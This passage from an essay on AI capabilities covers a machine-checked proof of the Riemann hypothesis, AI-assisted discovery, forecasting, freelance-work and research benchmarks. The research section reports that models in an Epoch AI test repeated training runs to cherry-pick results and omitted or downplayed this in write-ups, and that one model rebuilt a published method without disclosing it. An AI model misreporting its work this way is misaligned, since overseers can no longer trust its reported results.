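Two of the additional checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result a day after its release. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo also found no errors. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider families that mathematicians sometimes include under the same name.

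On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed six checkers. Explaining the proof to people is going more slowly. Rubinstein used three companies' AI models to write a 265-page guide, but the guide relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

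### Known ideas or new ones?

The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis used no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that even this weaker result would require them. Dunn told Quanta Magazine that the proof was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", with connections between them that nobody had noticed. The full proof looks similar so far. Tao wrote that, on a very early analysis, it seems to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and automorphic forms. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

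This is strong evidence for the argument from aggregated knowledge. The knowledge was spread across more specialities than Alpöge had mastered, even after years of preparing for this problem. Nobody knew in advance which facts belonged together, whereas in the controlled experiments described earlier the question always specified which facts to join. Alpöge supplied the central analogy, but according to the letter, Claude then made dozens of contributions as surprising as the length of the chain.

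It is less clear whether any of this counts as a new idea. Theta lifts and Stepanov's argument are both decades old, but using a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts in place of multiplicity seems to be new. Stepanov's own argument also combined known facts, since mathematicians had known for centuries that a polynomial can't have more roots than its degree. If a new combination of old tools doesn't count as a new idea, then few human proofs contain one either.

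A stricter test is whether a proof introduces a concept that others use elsewhere. In the 1830s Évariste Galois used groups, a way of describing symmetry, to explain which equations can be solved by a formula, and groups later spread through mathematics and physics. No AI proof has clearly done anything comparable so far. It is too early to judge the Riemann proof this way because people are still working out what is in it, though the Lean and Mathlib communities expect it to contain new ideas that need explaining.

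Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the result to Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which commentators at first took for a mistake. Like that move, Claude's choice was unexpected and turned out to be right, but AlphaGo chose its move alone, while a number theorist guided Claude.

De Toffoli and Duede, who work on the philosophy of mathematics, object to calling such results proofs, because they think a proof has to be something that people can share, understand and gain insight from. This is a serious point about the purpose of mathematics, but a weak objection to superhuman ability. The statement is true and nobody had been able to establish it before, whether or not the 17 million lines count as a proof.

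Tao (2026) raised a related worry shortly before the Navier–Stokes announcement. He pointed out that the answer itself would hardly change weather forecasting or other uses of the equations. Much of the problem's value lay in the methods people might develop while trying to solve it, and an AI solution could spoil it for that purpose. The Landau–Siegel result is more encouraging, since people turned it into a three-page proof within about a month. But that argument was short enough for people to analyze with an AI's help, and the Riemann proof is much longer.

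OpenAI's 377 results don't show how many other problems its models tried and failed to solve, and models might have solved only the famous problems that happened to suit them. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely answers this concern, because people had named it for decades as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035. Because people had singled out the problem before AI solved it, the proof is much better evidence of general mathematical ability than any one of the 377 results.

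### Why a proof checker makes such a difference

A person reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish the 250,000-page draft, and the result would still be hard to trust. If each of the 819,000 theorems and lemmas had a 99.99% chance of being right, about 82 would be wrong, and the chance that all were right would be practically zero. Lean checks every step, so an argument doesn't become less reliable as it gets longer.

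On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also set out to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Another expert had already been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Readers of an ordinary proof can't be sure they have found every error.

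A checker also lets a mathematician skip the failed attempts and read only the one that passes, and it can reward correct proofs during training, as it did for AlphaProof. We can't tell from the proofs how much of the ability behind them came from this training and how much from reading mathematics, but both are easier in a field where results stay true and a computer can confirm them.

Very little other work has these advantages. If an AI system wrote a 250,000-page plan for reforming a health service, no program could confirm that the plan would work, and one false assumption early on could ruin everything after it.

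Even in mathematics, checking a proof doesn't show whether the statement was worth proving. Erdős, Riemann and the Clay Institute had chosen the most famous problems that AI solved in 2026, and generations of mathematicians had confirmed that the problems mattered. Claude's result in August is a small exception, because nobody had asked for it and Claude judged it worth writing up. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then studied how it related to earlier research, which Lean can't determine.

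## Observed cases: combining scattered knowledge in science and forecasting

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, combined findings from published papers to propose that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and painful in the cold. Nobody had suggested this in print. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less thick, platelets less likely to clump, and blood vessels less prone to narrow. Others reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have thick blood that clumps easily. Swanson drew on 25 articles about fish oil and 34 about Raynaud's. The two groups didn't cite each other, so someone who followed the references in one wouldn't have reached the other.

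As Swanson later noted, doctors at Albany Medical College reported a trial in 1988 that supported the idea. In the trial, described in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), thirty-two patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's alone, but not in those who had it as part of another disease.

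Swanson then found eleven indirect links between magnesium deficiency and migraine. Trials of magnesium have since had mixed results, so even a plausible hypothesis pieced together from published facts needs to be tested.

If one person could do this with the databases of the 1980s, a system that has read almost everything should be able to do it often. But people who report AI discoveries often confuse three achievements: finding a result that is already published, combining published facts to reach a new conclusion, and going beyond what the published facts imply.

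### Patel's challenge

In August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice possible cures. Amodei had no full answer, but suggested that the models had enough knowledge and were not yet skilled enough to combine it. He expected biology to suit them best, because discoveries there depend more on knowing many facts than on finding a formula.

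Another early answer was that models probably had made discoveries and people hadn't asked for them. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) recalls this as a quip from 2023 and concedes that it had since become less convincing.

Patel raised the question again on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, this time with magnesium and migraine as the example. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can't do this on demand either. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but few notice that all four come from an old word for luck until someone points it out. Alexander thought discoverers rely on good instincts about which combinations to try, because there are too many to try them all. Patel answered that some people do manage it. The archaeologist David Anthony used shared words, such as those for wheels and carts, to argue that many Indian and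 European languages had a common source, about a decade before genetic evidence supported this.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave a simpler explanation in the same conversation. He said that nobody had trained models to make such connections and that hardly anyone had built software to help them do it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke also suggested that the software was missing.

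People keep thinking in the background and sometimes get an idea long after they stopped working on a problem, while a model does nothing between questions. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern proposes a loop that picks two concepts at random from a store, asks a model for a surprising link between them, and has a second model score the result. Good ideas are added to the store, where they can be combined with others. Gwern guesses that this could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run.

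Filtering ideas may be a bigger problem than the cost of generating them. Suppose that one in a million of the 500 billion pairs in a store of a million facts contains a valuable idea, and that the second model accepts 90% of the valuable pairs and only 1% of the worthless ones. It would pass about 450,000 good ideas and 5 billion bad ones, or about 11,000 bad ideas for every good one. In mathematics, a proof checker could sort through many of these with little compute, but in medicine each would need an experiment, so the loop would be useful there only with a far more accurate filter or a better way to choose pairs.

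By June 2026, AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, Patel told Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, that the disproof was the kind of connection the original question had asked for. Patel admitted to "totally moving the goalpost" by now asking for interesting new problems and concepts. The two also discussed why the conjecture had lasted so long. Most people believed it and tried to prove it, whereas a company can easily have some copies of a model try to prove a statement while others try to disprove it.

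Sanderson expected many more such connections and gave an older human example. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery had found a formula for how the zeros of the zeta function are spaced:

$$1-\left(\frac{\sin \pi u}{\pi u}\right)^2$$

Here $u$ is the distance between two zeros, measured in average gaps. The value is near 0 when $u$ is small, so two zeros are rarely very close together. Montgomery happened to meet the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognised the formula from work on the energy levels of atomic nuclei. A model trained on both number theory and nuclear physics should be able to notice the match without a chance meeting.

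Sanderson thought that if the Riemann hypothesis could be proved by linking existing fields, the proof would tell us little about AI's ability to do office work. If the proof required a new body of theory, the ability to develop that theory would probably matter across the economy. The proof that followed in November seems closer to the first case, although it relied on a different link from the one Dyson saw.

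### Answers that were already in print

GPT-5 found papers that already contained solutions to ten Erdős problems listed as open on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a serious misrepresentation, since his site marked a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

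GPT-5 had found existing solutions rather than producing new ones, but this was still useful. Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and a paper that solves one may not mention him or may use different terms. One solution was in an old paper in German. A keyword search easily misses such papers, while a model can recognise the same problem in other words. The episode also shows why someone who knows the field needs to check claims of novelty, since even Bloom had not known about these papers.

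When a model answers from memory, it is harder to tell whether it combined separate facts or retrieved an existing answer, because the answer may have been in its training data even if the model can't identify the source. Swanson's claim was easier to check because someone could list the two groups of papers and look for references between them.

### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses several copies of its Gemini model to propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. In one test, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it about pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. These pieces build a virus-like shell but lack the tail that a virus needs to enter a cell, yet they turn up in many species. After years of work, Penadés's team had found that the shells attach to tails from many different viruses, and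 that each kind of tail fits different bacteria, but they had not yet published this. The system ranked the same hypothesis first after two days.

The team had published a paper in 2023 showing that these shells take tails from viruses, and the system had access to it. The system still had to infer that tails from different viruses would let the shells enter different species. Penadés said that the pieces had all been published separately and the system had put them together. This is joining in Swanson's sense, but it required a much smaller inference, and Penadés had already chosen a question that had an answer.

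In another test, the system looked for existing drugs that might reduce liver scarring. It suggested three types of target, and Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two others from the literature. In small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue, drugs aimed at two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring, while drugs aimed at Peltz's two did not. Five targets are too few to show that the AI chooses better than an expert. Researchers had already reported that one of the successful types of drug counters scarring, so the system was partly finding something already known.

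Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, took on more of the research process. It looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping certain eye cells clear away waste, and it suggested drugs to try. People ran the experiments, and Robin analyzed the results and used them to choose the next drugs. The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma. Ripasudil worked in cells in a dish, but many drugs that do so fail in patients. Scientists had also already studied related drugs for other eye diseases.

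These cases are a better answer to Patel's original question than anything available in 2023. They don't show how often the systems are right, because people chose which hypotheses to test, and a laboratory can test only a few. None of these results had been supported by a trial in patients, as Swanson's was.

### Predicting the results of experiments

BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether models can predict results in neuroscience. Each question shows two versions of a paper's abstract, with the same background and methods but different results, only one of which is real. For example, activity in a brain region might rise in one version and fall in the other. The researchers measured how surprising a model found each version:

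$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's answer.

The models averaged 81% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on a question averaged 66%. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods as well. The researchers checked for signs that the models had memorised the papers and found none.

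This is good evidence for one form of aggregated knowledge, since a model can draw on patterns in thousands of papers across the field. But the researchers later found that a model with only 124 million parameters, trained on neuroscience papers alone, roughly matched the experts, so a system can do well on this task without much reasoning. Choosing between two results also doesn't require coming up with the experiment, the step where a scientist's judgement matters most.

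### Forecasts that events can grade

Questions about future events avoid the problem of answers hidden in published text, because the events haven't happened yet. A good forecast also often has to combine facts from different areas, such as a country's election law, polls and courts.

Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that a forecaster's accuracy means little by itself, since anyone can correctly predict that the sun will rise. Tests therefore compare forecasters on the same questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives a team of bots a score against a team of professionals on each yes-or-no question of

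$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability a team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 75%, the bots score about −22. The average scores in Wilson's analysis show how quickly the gap closed:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
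| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The questions change each season, so the worse scores in early 2025 don't necessarily mean that the bots got worse. The last two scores are too close to show further improvement. The summer results also show a limit to combining forecasts. The ten best bots did about as well as the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so adding many weaker bots made the combined forecasts worse.

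The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, including bots. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a bot called laertes led the summer contest on 20 August 2026 with 661 points, and bots held five of the top ten places. The system from Mantic, a London company, was fifth with 533 points. It finished first, ahead of all 676 other entrants, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов* (2026). Most of those entrants were ordinary members of the public, although the title calls them superforecasters. Mantic's rise from fifth to first in the last weeks suggests that a few questions can decide who wins, so the presence of several bots near the top is better evidence of how well bots forecast than which one won.

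De Neufville, who works with another AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judges that specialised AI forecasters are now at least as good as the best humans on ordinary questions, and that general models are about six months behind.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) argues that a system can score well on part of ForecastBench by copying market prices. The Forecasting Research Institute used this test when it reported parity between AI systems and superforecasters. Some of its questions give forecasters the current market price, which already combines what many traders know. Of 527 forecasters tested by August, none clearly beat the price once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so parity on these questions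 may mean only that AI systems and superforecasters both added little to the market price. The objection doesn't apply to ForecastBench's other questions, which have no market price.

A simple baseline matters in finance too. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared forecasts of company earnings by the startup Samaya with analysts' estimates, and the AI won 40 of 50 comparisons. If each were a coin toss, a result this good would happen about once in 80,000 tries. But about three-quarters of large American companies report earnings above analysts' estimates, so always guessing slightly higher than the analysts would also win most of the time. A fair test would measure how much better the AI did than that rule.

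Some forecasts can never be fully checked against outcomes, such as Alexander's example of how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats win, nobody sees what would have happened had they lost. Yet decisions usually depend on this kind of forecast, because a government or company wants to know what its choice will change.

### A model that knows nothing after 1911

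Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether AI can go beyond what is known. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it can derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which was finished in 1915. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis thinks AI must produce groundbreaking new conjectures, not just solve existing ones.

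The test has an unusually good verifier. Astronomers in 1911 knew that Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and that Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds of this per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In general relativity, the extra turn per orbit is

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a(1-e^2)}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ half the length of the orbit and $e$ a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury, this gives about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. A model could therefore check its theory against data it already had.

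Models with such a cutoff exist, but they are small. In late 2025, a team led by researchers at the University of Zurich introduced Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters. They trained separate versions on text up to 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, mainly so that historians could question a model whose answers aren't shaped by later events. Each version was trained on about 80 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-R1's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion, about 185 times as many. If a model like Ranke-4B failed Hassabis's test, the most likely reason would be its general weakness, so the failure would be little evidence about whether language models can make discoveries.

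There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a model as capable as today's best in the usual way. Developers could add practice on mathematics with checked answers, but they would have to keep later ideas out of the problems. Any success would also need careful checking for later knowledge, because a book from 1905 may include an introduction from 1960, and a researcher who knows the answer can easily give it away in the prompt.

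Even an undisputed discovery might count as a combination of existing knowledge. Bernhard Riemann described the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Patel suggested to Sanderson that general relativity connects the two, and that many of the biggest breakthroughs may be connections of this kind. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, distinguishes more sharply between combining knowledge and making a breakthrough. Slashdot reported in March 2025 that he thought AI was only filling in gaps between known facts, and that real breakthroughs require a system to question what it has learned and ask unexpected questions.

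Einstein's most unusual step was perhaps to see a possible clue about gravity in the fact that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. Asking a model for a theory that makes gravity consistent with special relativity already gives it part of that insight. A harder test would be to give the model everything known in 1911 and ask what physicists should work on next. Mercury's orbit could confirm a finished theory, but in 1911 nobody could have used it to judge whether someone had chosen a good question.

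## Tests on work that is hard to check

Systems trained by self-play beat people at Go, where the rules decide who won, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, which checks every line. The main objection to all three arguments is that much valuable work has no such check. Without one, self-play has no result to learn from, nobody can identify peak performance, and good combinations of facts get lost among useless ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection about AI research. A program can score a faster training run, but it can't easily score the choice of a hypothesis or the decision to drop one.

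The objection doesn't rule out good work in these areas. A model can learn to write business plans by imitating people, and it may outperform most of them by voting or specialisation, neither of which needs a verifier. Without a verifier, though, it lacks the usual way of surpassing the best people.

### Why some work is hard to check

Some results arrive too late to be practical for training. R1-Zero learned mathematics in 10,400 training steps. If each step required waiting five years to see the effects of a health reform, the same training would take 52,000 years, no matter how many reforms the system could try at once.

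Experts may also disagree about what is good. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A model trained with one such review as its reward would often learn from the wrong papers.

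Trials can take too long or do too much harm to be repeated many times. AlphaZero could lose a million games of chess without harming anyone, but a failed drug trial takes years of work and may injure patients. Someone may also have to choose the goal before there is anything to check, even in mathematics.

These difficulties don't always occur together. A drug trial is slow and expensive but can give a clear answer, while a designer can show a client a logo within the hour and still not know whether the next client would like it. A good score on a test that involves one difficulty is therefore weak evidence that an AI can handle the others.

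### A definition of open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. The observer studies everything the system has produced up to time $t$ and then predicts what it will produce at a later time $T$. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the error of that prediction. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every $T>t$, there is a still later $T'$ with

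$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

and learnable if, for all $t<t'<T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In other words, an observer who stops studying will be more and more surprised, and one who studies for longer predicts better. A television showing random noise isn't open-ended, because the observer soon learns all there is to know about the noise. If someone keeps switching to unrelated random channels, the observer keeps being surprised, but studying the old channels doesn't help to predict the new ones.

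Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that beat human players, while those players improved by studying its games. They don't count a language model trained on a fixed set of texts as open-ended, because an observer who has learned the patterns in those texts will eventually stop being surprised.

AlphaGo meets the definition of open-endedness even though every game has a clear winner, so a system can be open-ended without doing work that is hard to check. The definition also leaves the choice of goal to the observer, whose measure of error determines which features matter. A system could forever produce obscure theorems that are novel and learnable but that no mathematician wants. Hughes and colleagues hope that language models can help, because the models have learned from human text what people find interesting.

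### Freelance projects and office tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. The projects include animation, architecture, game development and data analysis, and took the professionals 29 hours on average. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

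In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of all the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows how much had changed by November 2026:

| Date | System | Projects completed at least as well as the professional |
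|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

This is strong evidence against the view that AI improves only where a program can check the answer. On most projects, Fable 5.2 still falls short of the specialist who did the original work. But few animators can also design a building, and probably no single freelancer could complete 41% of such a varied set. The system may therefore already beat every individual across the whole test, as the argument from aggregated knowledge would predict.

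The evaluators' judgements may be less dependable than their 94% agreement rate in 2025 suggests, because nearly every project they saw was a failure. Two evaluators who each approved 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. When they had to say which of two AI submissions was better, or call it a tie, they agreed 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They spent only about 11 minutes on each project, which is enough to notice a corrupted file but perhaps not a subtle error in an engineering drawing. Such errors matter more now that many submissions look professional.

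The index also leaves out some of the work that is hardest to check. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Even a score of 100% would not show that AI can do such projects.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and that the models could not yet replace its staff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November report in which, again, no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The models tested included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. One organisation's tasks can't give a precise measure, but the result is compatible with the score of 41%. A system that satisfies two clients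 in five is useful to people who can check its work but risky for others.

### Research questions

Some research tasks have a numerical score. For example, the company Prime Intellect had AI agents look for ways to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error in fewer steps than the starting method, which took 3,290. An agent could make a change, count the steps and keep the change if the number fell. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten human experts on several tasks of this kind.

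Epoch AI set a harder task that also had a score. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new method for the later stages of training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared the results with a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training slower. At equal training times, the figure was 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

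Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the true level on average. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. So even when a test produces a number, someone may have to check how the system obtained it.

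Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method without saying so. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. A lack of original ideas can't be the whole explanation, because the models also had trouble making a known idea work. The test covers only one invention, though, and a model might do better on another.

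Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent on research questions without giving it a score to work toward. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave them to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They gave it 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

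The agent did all the engineering without help. It proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken, but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. In both projects, it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course again, and finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

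The agent also asked other AI systems to review its drafts. Over dozens of rounds, its own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. This complicates the verification objection, because the agent had a fairly good critic and still didn't improve, mostly responding by adding caveats to its findings. A developer might train a model to respond better to criticism, but that would require many more projects like these, each lasting days.

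The study in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) covered only two projects, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that their well-known position in the debate about self-improving AI could have influenced the study. They report that the team disagreed about whether the agent lacked creativity or just couldn't abandon its first approach.

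*ResearchGym* (2026) tested an agent based on the older GPT-5 on a range of research tasks. The agent improved on the methods it was given in only one of 15 evaluations, but in a single run it surpassed the solution from a paper that a major conference had highlighted. At a success rate of one in 15, about two-thirds of training groups of 16 attempts would include at least one success to reward. The obstacle is that each attempt is a research project, which takes far more resources than a page of algebra.

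### Choosing between ideas

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two research proposals on AI safety, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. A model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so the best result was barely distinguishable from luck.

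Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored close to 50%, and Astra scored lower. Astra also produced the main ideas for the minimum spanning tree algorithm that month. Its success on a problem that people had already chosen evidently didn't mean it could recognise the research that experts would choose. TASTE scores had not risen as Remote Labor Index scores had over the previous year.

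People, at 77%, also disagree with the labels on almost a quarter of the pairs. Since the labels come from experts, the test couldn't reveal superhuman judgement, for the same reason as with Cunningham's mislabelled wolf. Checking a label would mean carrying out both proposals and waiting, perhaps for years, to see which proved more useful.

### Faster research at Anthropic

The weak results in these research tests seem to conflict with evidence from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic's models are now improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI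 in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On that estimate, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast. The size of the acceleration is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

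A simple formula shows how AI could double the pace of research without being able to do research alone. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work by a factor of $s$ and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If AI does half the work a hundred times faster, the whole project goes about twice as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan use this principle, known as Amdahl's law, to argue that the slowest part of research could limit progress. At Anthropic, people can choose the questions and judge the results while AI does much of the engineering, the kind of work that the agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study did well.

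METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so a company could double its pace on those while improving more slowly at everything else. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

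### Whether practice in mathematics and code helps elsewhere

Training on checked answers could improve work that nobody can check if it taught general habits, such as looking for mistakes or trying another approach. Playing poker made SPIRAL's models better at mathematics, which is some evidence for this, but mathematics also has checkable answers.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues compared more than 20 open models trained for reasoning, and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little in other areas. They then trained a model with 14 billion parameters only on mathematics, in two ways, and found that the effect on other tasks depended on the training method. Rewarding correct answers improved the model's performance in mathematics and on many other tasks. Training it to imitate worked solutions also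 improved its mathematics, but often made it worse at tasks that don't involve reasoning, such as following instructions.

Another 2025 study, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on checked answers in six areas. Mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from other areas, whereas logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when the models practised on them directly. The researchers attribute this to base models having already read a great deal about the first three areas, so that training in any area can bring out what they know. If that is right, transfer should be weakest for work that people rarely write down, such as managing a team.

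*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training models on multiple-choice medical questions with known answers also improved their performance on open-ended medical questions, which a grader marks against written criteria. This transfer is narrower than from algebra to business strategy, because the same medical knowledge helps with both kinds of question.

Models' scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sharply in a year when developers were training heavily on checked answers, but this doesn't show that practice in mathematics made the models better at this work. Developers don't publish everything they train on. They may have had models practise office work directly, or just given them better software for opening and inspecting files, which would have prevented many of the failures of 2025.

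### Substitutes for a verifier

Developers can also try to build a verifier where none exists, for example by using a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might include telling the patient to call an ambulance and asking about other symptoms. A second model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training this way raised scores on a set of medical questions by up to about 30% compared with training on a single overall mark from the second model.

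Rubrics work less well when quality is hard to put into words. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed criteria for each freelance project, but found that a design could meet them and still fall short of professional standards. They switched to having people judge the work as a whole.

Another approach is to let a model judge the whole answer, as a person would. The trouble is that training searches for whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this by letting one large model stand in for human judgement and training smaller judges to predict its ratings. When they generated many answers and kept the one a small judge liked best, the change in true quality closely followed

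$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

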